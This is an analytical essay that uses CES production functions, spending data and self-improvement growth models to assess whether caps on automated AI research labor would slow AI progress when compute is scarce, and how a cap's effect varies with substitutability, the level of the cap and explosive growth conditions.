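# Whether compute bottlenecks make limits on automated AI research labor irrelevant

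## The inputs to AI research and the case that a labor cap would change little

AI research, the work of making AI models more capable, has two main inputs. Research labor is the thinking, coding and decision-making, whether people or AI systems do it. Compute is the processing power of the specialized chips on which researchers test ideas and train models. People did nearly all of the labor until early 2025, but AI companies now hand a growing share of it to their own models. *When AI Builds AI* (2026), by Toner, Beers and colleagues, reports that participants in a 2025 workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology worried that people would understand and control the research less and have less time to react to its results. One remedy would be to limit the research labor that AI systems do. Some people reply that a limit would hardly matter, because the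 companies are short of chips and already have plenty of researchers.

The question became practical in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called on leading developers to coordinate a slowdown. Anthropic also published measurements meant to support such a slowdown, as Wheatley (2026) reported in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*. Two months later, the outside evaluation group METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Citing that assessment, AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier.

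### From an idea to a better model

An improvement usually starts as a guess. For example, a researcher might suspect that a language model would learn more from the same amount of text if the company filtered out low-quality pages more strictly. To test this, somebody has to write the filter, build the filtered dataset, and choose what to measure and what to compare it with. Up to this point, labor is nearly the only input.

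The team then uses its chips to train two small models, one on the filtered text and one on the old mix, and compares them. Small tests need few chips, so a company can run many side by side and drop the ideas that fail. Ideas that pass go on to larger tests, since a gain in a small model can shrink or vanish in a big one. Anthropic met this problem in a project it describes in *When AI builds itself*. Agents running on its Claude models worked on an open question in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, and did far better than two human researchers had done. But the result did not carry over cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells. Tests close to that size are often treated in the literature as a separate category, called near-frontier experiments. They tie up a lot of hardware, so a company can run only a few at a time. Finally, the company combines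 the changes that held up in one long training run, which produces the new model.

The tests and the final run use most of the compute, but they need labor too. Toner and colleagues divide the work between two jobs found at most leading AI companies. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, interpret unexpected results and decide which projects get compute. Research engineers write the code, watch for crashes, fix bugs and make things run faster. AI systems have taken on more of the engineers' work than the scientists'. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase, and Anthropic now says that coding, running experiments and producing results take almost no human time, though they still take a lot of compute. For now, humans are mostly better at choosing which problems matter and which results to trust.

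### Three uses of compute, and labor that runs on chips

AI companies use experiment compute to run tests, training compute for the long jobs that produce their main models, and inference compute to run trained models for paying customers or their own staff.

These categories overlap in places. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model attempts a task many times and learns from the attempts that succeed, but the attempts are inference. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, classify these attempts as "internal inference", together with evaluations and the coding agents that staff use.

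An automated researcher, like those coding agents, is a model running on inference compute. To add a human researcher, a company has to recruit one and pay a salary, but to add an automated one it needs chips. The safety project above took the agents 800 cumulative hours and about $18,000 in compute, or a little over $22 per hour of agent work. Labor and compute are therefore no longer separate resources. If the number of chips is fixed, chips running automated researchers can't run experiments, so a limit on automated researchers would free some hardware for experiments. Dean and Larsen avoid the overlap by counting all internal inference that serves capability research as research compute.

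### How companies divide their money and their chips

The research organization Epoch AI has broken down spending at three companies for which enough information is public or has leaked. The percentages are shares of each company's total expenses.

| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | Z.ai, first half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and training compute | $4.1 billion (42%) | $142 million (45%) | $183 million (59%) |
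| Inference compute | $2.7 billion (28%) | $38 million (12%) | $9 million (3%) |
| Staff | $2.9 billion, including other costs (30%) | $48 million (15%) | $72 million (23%) |
| Other | (in the row above) | $86 million (27%) | $48 million (15%) |
| Total | $9.7 billion | $314 million | $312 million |

The figures for MiniMax and Z.ai, both Chinese developers, come from the documents they filed to sell shares. The Anthropic figures are less reliable because Epoch AI pieced them together from press reports of the company's own projections. All three companies spent more on research and training compute than on their entire staff. MiniMax spent about three times as much, Z.ai about two and a half times, and Anthropic at least 1.4 times. Research accounted for about 60% of Anthropic's compute spending.

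Spending has grown enormously since. According to the research firm Sacra, Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, more than its total expenses for all of 2025. OpenAI spent about $16.3 billion on cloud compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has testified that the company would spend $50 billion in 2026. These totals do not separate research from serving customers, so we can't tell from them whether the 2025 split still holds. The boom in paid use during 2026 could well have raised the share spent on serving customers.

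Anthropic's September *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* tracks where the company's compute goes, but divides it differently. According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet IT之家, about 6% of research and development compute went to safety research during one week in July, and safety made up about 12% of the research that AI systems carried out. Anthropic calls both figures conservative because they exclude work that makes models both safer and more capable. The figures give some indication of priorities, but they do not show how compute is split among experiments, final training runs and the inference that powers research agents, which would be the most useful breakdown for judging a limit on automated labor. The 64% for capability research and 19% for customers in Dean and Larsen's model disclosure are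 made-up figures that illustrate what a company could publish.

### What a labor cap would limit

A labor cap is any limit on the number, speed, capability or use of automated researchers in AI research. It could limit how many copies of a model do research at once, limit how fast each copy works, exclude models above a certain skill level from research, or reserve some tasks for people, such as choosing which experiments to run.

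Companies or regulators could also set the limit in terms of compute. Anthropic has discussed restricting the share of compute available to AI research agents, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Such a rule would limit the number and speed of agents together, and the company would choose how to balance the two. Alternatively, the cap could apply only after a threshold is crossed. The think tank IFP proposes thresholds for automated research activities likely to pose severe risks. Past a threshold, companies would have incentives to move resources into safety work or into spreading existing AI more widely.

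How much a labor cap would take away depends heavily on its form. IT之家 reports that, by Anthropic's index of automation, Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026 and was at least a collaborator on more than 90%. Claude models also did the grading, so the numbers deserve some caution. A rule against AI-led research would therefore affect roughly a quarter of the work, and a rule against any AI help would affect nearly all of it. Neither would directly limit the chips that run experiments, as a research-compute cap would.

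### The argument that a cap would change little

Laid out in steps, the argument for irrelevance goes like this:

1. AI software improves when researchers find out which ideas work, and they find out by running experiments.
2. Experiments need compute, and more researchers do not reduce the amount an experiment needs.
3. Compute is already the scarce input: companies have more ideas worth testing than chips to test them on.
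4. Extra labor therefore adds little, because new ideas join a queue for the same hardware.
5. Removing labor costs little for the same reason, because the queue gets shorter while the chips stay busy.
6. So a labor cap would hardly slow progress.

The opening premise has good support from AI researchers. Anthropic argues that breakthrough ideas arrive years apart and that most progress in between consists of scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. On this view, the pace depends largely on how many experiments a company can run and how soon the results come back. Some evidence also suggests that experiments need more and more compute. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates the compute used to develop 36 innovations in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Among the innovations that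 took significant resources, the compute needed doubled every year.

Chips are also in short supply. The price of an hour of chip time rose about 30% in the early months of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Sacra notes that Anthropic bought $5 billion of short-term compute at prices high enough to reduce its margins. Podcast Digest's *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment* reports that Anthropic's chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, has set a minimum amount of compute for model development, which the company will protect even when this makes it harder to serve customers.

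But compute and labor can both be scarce. Epoch AI mentions in the same article that Meta offered top researchers enormous pay packages in 2025, and it is hard to see why a company would do this if extra labor added little. Meta may have been paying for rare judgment, which more workers would not supply, but then the quality of labor matters a great deal. Researchers can also be very useful even when a large share of the budget goes to compute, because a company that spends sensibly buys more of each input until another dollar on chips and another dollar on people bring the same return. The supply of chips available to leading AI companies is not fixed either. OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and they have been outbidding others for more.

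The inference that removing labor would matter little because adding it would is weaker still. In a bakery with one oven and ten bakers, adding or losing one baker changes output very little. Losing nine would leave the oven empty for much of the day. So even if chips are the bottleneck now, the argument that a cap would change little applies only to caps that leave enough labor to use the chips fully and sensibly.

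### The argument that a cap would slow progress a great deal

People who expect a labor cap to matter can accept that experiments need compute. Their argument runs:

1. AI software improves with what researchers learn from experiments, and an experiment can teach them a lot or nothing.
2. How much they learn from a given amount of compute depends on labor: on choosing the right test, designing it to be small, writing efficient code without bugs and reading the results correctly.
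3. Automated researchers already do much of this labor, and they are getting better at it.
4. Extra or better labor therefore gets more progress out of the same chips.
5. Removing that labor means that the same chips yield less progress.
6. So a labor cap would slow progress a great deal.

The argument's strength is its claim that labor determines how much research a given amount of compute yields. A bug that ruins a large test wastes every chip-hour used on it, and an engineer who makes training code run twice as fast has, for that code, effectively doubled the hardware. Models can now speed up training code too. In a recurring test at Anthropic, Claude has to speed up code that trains a small model, and its average speedup rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. The test has a fixed goal and starting code with a lot of room for improvement, so speedups on code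 that expert teams have already tuned are unlikely to come close to that. But the result does show that labor can substitute for compute in the way the argument requires.

Companies with few chips offer a rougher test. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (the company behind Z.ai) combined. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* calls this a huge handicap for running experiments, but notes that such companies can try to compensate by using compute more efficiently. Barnett concludes that caps on compute alone would be unlikely to change the course of innovation dramatically, which is consistent with many useful ideas needing only modest tests. Neither finding is decisive, because trailing companies can copy methods that others used their compute to discover, and past innovations that needed little compute are a weaker guide to future ones if the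 compute needed for the most demanding innovations keeps doubling.

The claim that most needs proof is that good researchers save enough compute to offset a shortage of chips. If they saved only 20%, for example, a labor cap would be a minor hindrance. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, takes a position between the two camps, in which researchers need compute to test their ideas and compute is useful only if researchers have ideas worth testing, so a shortage of either limits the value of the other. The predicted effect of a labor cap depends heavily on the elasticity of substitution, which is economists' measure of how easily one input replaces another.

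## How much a cap changes at each degree of substitutability

To make forecasts with the elasticity of substitution, economists put it into a production function, a formula that gives the output from any combination of inputs. Much of the debate about compute bottlenecks uses the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function. In Forethought's research note *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson used it to examine whether AI systems could keep speeding up AI progress without more hardware. With values for two parameters, one can use the same function to calculate the effect of a labor cap.

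### The formula

For AI research, the CES function is:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is the speed of software progress, K is experiment compute and L is research labor. All three are multiples of today's level, so L = 10 means ten times today's research labor. When K and L are both 1, Y is 1 whatever the parameters.

The parameter α, between 0 and 1, is the weight on compute, and 1 − α is the weight on labor. At today's levels, 1% more compute raises the speed of progress by α%, and 1% more labor raises it by (1 − α)%.

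The parameter ρ determines how easily the inputs replace each other. It is another way of writing the elasticity of substitution, σ:

ρ = (σ − 1)/σ, or equivalently σ = 1/(1 − ρ)

For example, σ = 0.5 gives ρ = (0.5 − 1)/0.5 = −1, and ρ = −0.2 gives σ = 1/1.2, or about 0.83. Compute and labor are complements when ρ is negative and substitutes when it is positive. Kwa (2026), who uses the same formula for coding and researchers' other work, compares complements to left and right shoes and substitutes to butter and margarine.

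At σ = 1, ρ is 0 and the formula as written would require dividing by zero. As ρ gets closer and closer to 0, however, the result approaches the Cobb-Douglas function:

Y = K^α × L^(1 − α)

At the other extreme, as σ falls toward 0, Y approaches the smaller of K and L. In the shoe example, ten left shoes and three right ones make three pairs.

Davidson gives compute and labor equal weights (α = 0.5). He defended this choice in the comments on the LessWrong copy of his note, *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, arguing that equal weights are roughly right because companies clearly want more of both inputs.

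Some models leave out labor, which removes the need to choose a degree of substitutability. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) treats experiment compute as the only input to algorithmic progress, partly to simplify the mathematics. This is equivalent to setting α = 1, so a labor cap has no effect in the model, but only by assumption.

### The speed ceiling

Suppose a company had unlimited research labor but no more experiment compute than today. With complements, ρ is negative, so L^ρ shrinks as L grows. At ρ = −1, for instance, L^ρ is 1/L, which is 0.01 when labor is 100 times today's level. With unlimited labor the term disappears, and since K = 1, only the weight on compute is left:

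Maximum Y = α^(1/ρ)

With equal weights, this is 2^(1/|ρ|), where |ρ| is ρ without its minus sign. At ρ = −0.2, for example, the maximum is 2^5 = 32, so no number of researchers, however clever or fast, could make progress more than 32 times as fast as it is today. Davidson's figures are below, with σ added.

| ρ | σ | Speed ceiling (multiple of today's speed) |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 4 |
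| −0.4 | 0.71 | 6 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 32 |
| −0.15 | 0.87 | 102 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 1,024 |
| 0 (Cobb-Douglas) | 1 | none |

The ceiling is very sensitive to ρ. The −0.4 row is based on an estimate of σ = 0.7 for US manufacturing, which gives ρ = −0.43 before rounding. At −0.43, the ceiling is 5 rather than 6.

A ceiling on progress can also be irrelevant if approaching it takes too much labor. At ρ = −1, ten times today's labor brings progress to 1.8 times today's speed, close to the maximum of 2. But at ρ = −0.2, a company would need about 14,000 times today's labor to reach even half the maximum speed.

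Neither end of the table can be literally true. Cobb-Douglas has no ceiling, but *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) points out that no number of researchers could make infinite progress in five minutes, because they would have to wait for experiments to finish. A hard ceiling also fails in the limit. In a toy example that Davidson credits to the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, enough automated researchers could replace the experiments by doing a neural network's arithmetic in their heads. The formula is at best an approximation over some middle range.

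### Could the ceiling really be low?

Davidson considers a ceiling below 10 implausible, which rules out values of ρ below about −0.3. He also doubts that the ceiling is below 30. He thinks a practically unlimited supply of superb researchers could do a lot with today's chips by running smaller tests, stopping unpromising ones early, speeding up every layer of the software and coming up with much better ideas to test. A washing machine factory has few comparable opportunities, so estimates from manufacturing may exaggerate the bottleneck. He puts ρ between −0.2 and 0, a judgment based on working through the possibilities and talking to AI researchers.

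A sceptic can accept a low ceiling and argue that experiments may be so important that even perfect researchers would speed up progress only fivefold. Davidson himself calls this a viable reply. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) gives it some support. For that paper, five current or former employees of leading AI companies considered a scenario where 30 digital copies replace each employee and every copy thinks 30 times as fast, which gives 900 times as much research labor. They guessed that progress would be 2 to 20 times faster, and most named the running time of experiments as the main constraint.

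In the CES formula with equal weights, a speedup of 2 from 900 times the labor corresponds to a ρ of about −1, and a speedup of 20 to about −0.07. The match is rough because the scenario also let compute keep growing at its recent pace. Still, five people's guesses cover most of the disputed range, so the interviews can't settle the dispute. They do show that some people inside the industry could believe the ceiling is below 10.

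Greenblatt has a different objection, about the baseline for measuring speedups. Greenblatt imagines a world with today's chips but only one AI researcher, Bob, who thinks ten times more slowly than a normal person. Bob could pick ρ = −0.4 from the table and conclude that even billions of superhuman colleagues would make progress only about 6 times faster. But today's companies, with human staff, already make progress far more than 6 times faster than Bob.

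Davidson replies that Bob would be using the wrong weights. Bob can't use the chips he has, so he would gain almost nothing from more compute and a great deal from more labor. Equal weights describe a company that is short of both. I think this answers the objection as stated, but an awkward coincidence remains. If the ceiling is low, extra labor was very valuable up to today's level and is about to stop being valuable. Greenblatt finds this hard to believe, particularly because the compute available for experiments has grown by about eight orders of magnitude in 13 years while labor has grown by only three or four. If compute and labor were strong complements, labor should have become a severe bottleneck along the way.

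Davidson accepts that this is evidence against low values of ρ when K is raw compute. He thinks it is weaker evidence when K is the number of near-frontier experiments, which has not grown in the same way because the largest training runs have grown too. A ceiling as low as 2 is therefore hard to defend for raw compute, but a ceiling of around 10 remains possible if the relevant input is large experiments.

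### A loose cap

Suppose automated researchers would raise research labor to 100 times today's level without a cap, and a cap holds it at 10 times. Experiment compute stays at today's level, and the weights are equal. The example leaves out any chips the cap frees for experiments, and it compares speeds at one moment, before faster progress produces better automated researchers.

At σ = 0.5, ρ is −1 and the calculation is short:

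Without the cap: Y = 1/(0.5 + 0.5/100) = 1/0.505 = 1.98

With the cap: Y = 1/(0.5 + 0.5/10) = 1/0.55 = 1.82

Dividing 1.98 by 1.82 gives 1.09, so uncapped progress is only 9% faster. Both cases are already near the ceiling of 2. The other values of σ work the same way. The highest of them, 2.58, is an estimate from company data in Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*

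| σ | ρ | Speed without the cap (L = 100) | Speed with the cap (L = 10) | Uncapped ÷ capped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.01)^−1 = 1.98 | (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1)^−1 = 1.82 | 1.09 |
| 0.71 | −0.4 | (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.158)^−2.5 = 3.92 | (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.398)^−2.5 = 2.45 | 1.6 |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.398)^−5 = 5.99 | (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.631)^−5 = 2.77 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 0 | 100^0.5 = 10 | 10^0.5 = 3.16 | 3.2 |
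| 2.58 | 0.612 | (0.5 + 0.5 × 16.78)^1.633 = 35.4 | (0.5 + 0.5 × 4.10)^1.633 = 4.61 | 7.7 |

With the cap, software progress that would otherwise take a year would take about 13 months at σ = 0.5, 19 months at ρ = −0.4, a little over two years at ρ = −0.2, a little over three years under Cobb-Douglas, and more than seven and a half years at σ = 2.58. The delay therefore ranges from about a month to more than six and a half years, depending on a parameter that nobody has measured well.

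A cap at ten times today's labor limits how much AI research accelerates, but progress is still faster than today at every degree of substitutability considered. Even where the cap reduces speed the most, progress is more than four times as fast as today.

Solving the formula for L gives the cap needed to halve the speed that progress would otherwise reach with 100 times today's labor. The cap would have to hold labor at 47 times today's level at σ = 2.58, 25 times under Cobb-Douglas, 12 times at ρ = −0.2, 5 times at ρ = −0.4 and roughly today's level at σ = 0.5. So a cap can still halve the speed of progress if compute and labor are strong complements, but it has to be much tighter.

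### A tight cap

Suppose instead that the cap cuts research labor to a tenth of today's level, so L = 0.1. At σ = 0.5:

Y = 1/(0.5 + 0.5/0.1) = 1/5.5 = 0.18

Progress falls to 18% of today's speed. It falls to 24% at ρ = −0.4, and to 28% at ρ = −0.2. Under Cobb-Douglas it falls to 0.1^0.5, or 32%, and at σ = 2.58 it falls to (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.244)^1.633, or 46%.

The tight cap reverses the order of the cases. With strong complements, the loose cap was almost harmless, but the tight cap slows today's pace more than in any other case. As in the bakery with one oven, losing some labor hardly matters until too little is left to keep the equipment busy. With perfect complements (σ = 0), the loose cap would have no effect, and the tight cap would cut progress to exactly a tenth.

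These percentages compare the capped speed with today's. Relative to an uncapped future in which labor reaches 100 times today's level, the tight cap still slows progress more when substitution is easy, because uncapped progress is then much faster. Uncapped progress would be about 11 times as fast as progress under the tight cap at σ = 0.5, 32 times as fast under Cobb-Douglas and 77 times as fast at σ = 2.58. The relevant comparison depends on whether the aim is to slow AI research from its current pace or to prevent it from accelerating.

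At every value of σ, moving from the loose cap to the tight one makes progress ten times slower (from 1.82 to 0.18, from 3.16 to 0.32 and from 4.61 to 0.46). The factor is exactly ten because the weights are equal and the caps are at ten times and a tenth of today's level. Going from σ = 0.5 to σ = 2.58 increases the slowdown from the loose cap about sevenfold, from a factor of 1.09 to a factor of 7.7. The level of the cap therefore matters at least as much as σ, and people can choose the cap but not σ.

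A ban on all AI help in research would probably push research labor below today's level, since Claude already contributes to nearly all of Anthropic's research. But staff would take back some of that work and drop the least useful parts, so a fall to a tenth of today's level is an extreme case.

Greenblatt describes a company much like the one in this example. It has OpenAI's resources, but its employees are aliens whose brains work ten times more slowly, and the best of them is about as good as OpenAI's median technical employee. He guesses it would progress perhaps ten times more slowly than OpenAI, and uses this to argue that much faster and better researchers would bring large gains. Davidson says that someone who believes in a low ceiling can resist this conclusion, because the aliens would be too slow to code all the experiments their chips could run, a problem human companies don't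 have. But this reply implies that a company with far too little labor would be very slow, so anyone who thinks compute and labor are strong complements should expect a tight cap to work.

The 46% at σ = 2.58 is less reliable than the other figures. When compute and labor are substitutes, the formula gives some progress even with no labor, and at σ = 2.58 that would be 0.5^1.633, or 32% of today's speed. Chips can do some useful searching with little supervision, such as automatically trying many model designs, but somebody has to set up the search and use the results. It seems very unlikely that a company with no researchers, human or automated, would keep progressing at a third of today's speed. If labor is essential, a tight enough cap must slow progress severely, even if compute and labor replace each other easily near today's levels.

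### How the weights and overlapping work change the numbers

Equal weights may overstate labor's weight. Ho and Whitfill estimate that compute makes up between 59% and 75% of research spending, with a central guess of about two thirds. In a competitive market, an input's share of spending should equal its weight, so α would be about 0.67. The ceiling then drops from 2 to 1.5 at ρ = −1, from 6 to 2.8 at ρ = −0.4 and from 32 to 7.6 at ρ = −0.2. Davidson considers ρ = −0.2 just about possible, but a ceiling of 7.6 is below the level he finds plausible.

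The loose cap also slows progress less with these weights. Under Cobb-Douglas, uncapped progress would be 10^0.33, or about 2.2, times as fast as capped progress, instead of 3.2 times. Equal weights with ρ = −0.2 also gave 2.2, so a moderate mistake about the weights can have the same effect on the estimate as a mistake about substitutability. Kwa cites Greenblatt's suggestion that the speed of research is roughly labor^0.55 × compute^0.45, which gives labor slightly more weight than compute and would raise the factor to 3.5.

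Every cap matters less after adjusting for the work that people or AI systems often duplicate when they work in parallel. Whitfill and Wu make this adjustment by raising research effort, the output of the CES formula, to a power λ of at most 1 to get the speed of progress. If λ were 0.5, which is only an illustration, each slowdown factor would shrink to its square root. The loose cap would then slow progress by a factor of 1.8 under Cobb-Douglas and 2.8 at σ = 2.58. The tight cap would leave 43% of today's speed at σ = 0.5, instead of 18%.

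### When a compute bottleneck makes a cap irrelevant

"Compute is the bottleneck" can mean that compute and labor are complements, that progress has a speed ceiling, or that extra labor would add little today. None of these implies that every labor cap is irrelevant, because a cap's effect depends on how strongly progress responds to labor over the range that the cap removes.

The labor elasticity measures this response. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, define an elasticity as the percentage change in output from a 1% change in one input, with the other inputs fixed. (The elasticity of substitution is a different quantity.) When K = 1, the CES formula gives:

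Labor elasticity = (1 − α)L^ρ / [α + (1 − α)L^ρ]

A cap is irrelevant when this elasticity stays close to zero over nearly the whole range between the capped level of labor and the level labor would otherwise reach. If labor and compute are complements, the elasticity falls as labor grows, so it is enough to check that it is close to zero at the cap. The cap is therefore irrelevant in this case if compute would still be the overwhelming bottleneck with labor at the capped level. If they are substitutes, the elasticity rises as labor grows, so a value close to zero at the cap does not show that the cap is irrelevant.

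With equal weights, the labor elasticity at today's levels is 0.5 for every value of σ, and it varies with σ only when labor moves away from today's level. At ten times today's labor, the elasticity is 0.09 at σ = 0.5, 0.28 at ρ = −0.4, 0.5 under Cobb-Douglas and 0.8 at σ = 2.58. So we could measure perfectly what one more researcher adds today and still know little about the effect of a cap that removes nine tenths of future labor.

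A cap's effect is negligible, for this comparison, if even unlimited labor would make progress no more than 10% faster than it is under the cap. At σ = 0.5, the cap would have to allow at least 10 times today's labor, which is why the loose cap was harmless. At ρ = −0.4 it would have to allow about 3,400 times today's labor, and at ρ = −0.2 about 380 million times. Under Cobb-Douglas, no level would be enough. If labor and compute are mild complements, compute does eventually become a bottleneck, but only at amounts of labor far above almost any cap anyone might propose.

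The sceptic's conclusion also holds more widely if labor's weight today is tiny. With σ = 0.5 and a weight of 95% on compute, going from 10 to 100 times today's labor raises research speed by only about half a percent. Cutting labor to a tenth of today's level would still leave 69% of today's speed, though cutting it to a hundredth would leave 17%. But a 5% weight on labor is hard to reconcile with what companies pay. At the three companies in Epoch AI's breakdown, staff accounted for at least a quarter of combined spending on staff and research compute, although not all of those employees do research.

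All of this assumes that α and ρ stay the same as labor grows, but they may change. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which forecasts AI progress, labor and compute act as complements, so further automation of coding matters less and less as experiment compute becomes scarce. But one of its developers expects that companies with vast amounts of labor would also shift toward research that needs less compute, which the model leaves out. That shift would keep labor useful for longer, so a cap would make more difference than a formula with fixed α and ρ suggests.

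Cunningham and colleagues doubt that anyone knows the shape of the function, because it depends on how much greater intelligence helps research and on how AI systems differ from people. They suggest that companies may be able to measure how strongly research responds to better AI without knowing the whole formula. To estimate the effect of a large cap, though, a company would also have to measure how that response changes as labor becomes much more plentiful or much scarcer relative to compute.

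## How the self-improvement loop changes the answer over time

The loose-cap example compared the speed of progress at one moment, with labor held at 10 times today's level instead of 100. Over months or years, faster progress also increases the amount of research labor. When automated researchers find an algorithm that does the same work with less compute, the company can use its existing chips to run more researchers, or to run a better model with the same compute. The larger or more capable workforce then finds the next improvement sooner. A labor cap breaks this loop, because better algorithms no longer lead to more research labor.

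Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) illustrates the loop with a toy model. One automated researcher writes one paper a month, and after two papers the same chips can run two researchers. If each doubling of the number of researchers takes 50% more papers than the last, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months, 1.1 months and so on, and infinitely many of them fit into eight months. If each doubling instead takes three times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. The threshold between speeding up and slowing down is reached when each doubling takes exactly twice as many papers as the last.

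With a cap of one automated researcher, the doublings in the explosive case take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, the same as in the fizzle. The cap makes no difference for the first two months, but by the eighth month the capped company is still working on its third doubling.

### The growth equation

Whitfill and Wu describe the same loop with an equation:

Rate of improvement in A = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ

A is the quality of a company's algorithms, K is experiment compute, and L is research labor. The CES formula F combines K and L into research effort, and the constant θ sets the overall pace.

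The exponent φ describes how past progress affects further progress. Dividing both sides by A shows that the percentage growth rate is proportional to A^(φ − 1). At φ = 1, constant research effort produces constant percentage growth. Below 1, research has diminishing returns. Researchers find the easiest improvements first, so the same effort produces smaller and smaller percentage gains. At φ = 0.75, for example, the percentage growth rate has halved by the time algorithms are 16 times better. Above 1, each discovery makes the next so much easier that growth speeds up even if effort stays constant.

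The exponent λ is the adjustment described earlier for work that gets duplicated when research is done in parallel. At λ = 0.6, doubling research effort makes progress about 52% faster instead of twice as fast.

The feedback enters through labor. Once AI systems can do everything human researchers do, Whitfill and Wu write:

L = H + A × K_inf / c

H is human labor, K_inf is inference compute and c is the compute needed to run one automated researcher with the original algorithms. When A doubles, the same chips run twice as many automated researchers.

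### When a cap decides whether growth explodes

Growth is explosive in this model if its percentage rate keeps rising, so that A reaches infinity at a finite date. Whitfill and Wu derive a condition for each range of σ, with chips and human staff fixed. In the table, γ is the weight on compute (α in the earlier formula). The last column follows from holding L constant in their equation.

| Elasticity of substitution | Explosive without a cap if | Explosive with labor held constant if |
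|---|---|---|
| σ below 1 | φ > 1 | φ > 1 |
| σ = 1 | φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1 | φ > 1 |
| σ above 1 | φ + λ > 1 | φ > 1 |

If σ is below 1, fixed experiment compute caps research effort, however many automated researchers there are. Once effort is near the cap, growth can keep accelerating only if φ is above 1. If σ equals 1, there is no cap, and research effort grows in proportion to A^(1 − γ), which adds (1 − γ)λ to the exponent on A. If σ is above 1, abundant labor can make up for scarce compute, so effort eventually grows in proportion to A, which adds the full λ to the exponent.

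A cap that holds labor constant also holds research effort constant. Only A^φ can then drive acceleration, so an explosion requires φ > 1 in every row. But if φ were above 1, AI progress would explode even with a fixed human staff and no automated researchers, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. In their model, then, a labor cap decides whether an explosion happens only if σ is at least 1, because below that an explosion almost certainly wouldn't happen even without the cap.

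Even when σ is below 1, a cap can prevent a large temporary speed-up. At ρ = −0.2 with equal weights, the speed ceiling was 32 times the starting speed. The penalty for parallel work reduces that to 8 times when λ = 0.6. Diminishing returns would eventually slow progress with or without a cap, but until then uncapped progress could be up to 8 times as fast from the same level of algorithms.

To see how the gap develops, suppose a cap freezes labor on the day that AI fully automates AI research. Software then doubles every 11 days or so, eight times as fast as before, and compute and labor have equal weights. Let φ be 0.75 and λ be 0.6, and hold the speed constant within each doubling. The doublings then take this long in total:

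| | No cap, σ = 0.5 | No cap, σ = 1 | No cap, σ = 2.58 | Cap, any σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 doublings (about 1,000-fold) | 6.4 months | 3.2 months | 2.2 months | 9.2 months |
| 20 doublings (about a million-fold) | 41 months | 5.5 months | 2.5 months | 61 months |

On the first day the cap has no effect in any column. By the twentieth doubling it has added 20 months at σ = 0.5 and more than four and a half years at σ = 1. The delay at σ = 0.5 is probably too long, because full automation would already have made labor plentiful, so extra labor would add less than equal weights imply. The calculation also leaves out any limit to how good software can get, which matters most in the columns with the fastest progress.

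### Why a limit on chips is not a limit on labor

A cap has these effects only if it holds L constant, which a limit on chips for research agents does not do. Suppose a rule allows agents a tenth of the inference compute they would otherwise use. At σ = 1, with the same parameters and very little human labor, progress is half as fast at every level of A. But each improvement in algorithms still lets the permitted chips run more agents. The exponent on A stays at 0.75 + 0.3 = 1.05, which is above 1, so the rule delays the explosion without preventing it.

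To keep labor constant, a limit on chips would have to fall by half every time better algorithms double the number of AI researchers a chip can run. A limit on the number of copies would also let labor grow if each copy became smarter or faster. A fixed limit that is strict at first can therefore be loose a year later.

### Returns to software research

The conditions for an explosion are often written with a single number, the returns to software research, or r. This is the number of times software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. For σ = 1, r equals (1 − γ)λ/(1 − φ), and progress accelerates if r is above 1. The parameters above give r = 0.3/0.25 = 1.2.

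Researchers estimate r by comparing past growth in algorithmic efficiency with growth in the research workforce. Eth and Davidson collected estimates made by Epoch AI: 0.8 for computer chess, 1.4 for image recognition (with a range of 0.8 to 2.4), and 1.6 for the data efficiency of game-playing systems. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates across three areas of AI range from 1.2 to 1.9. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), Chan, Winter and colleagues calculate that if r stayed at those levels and nothing else held research back, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation.

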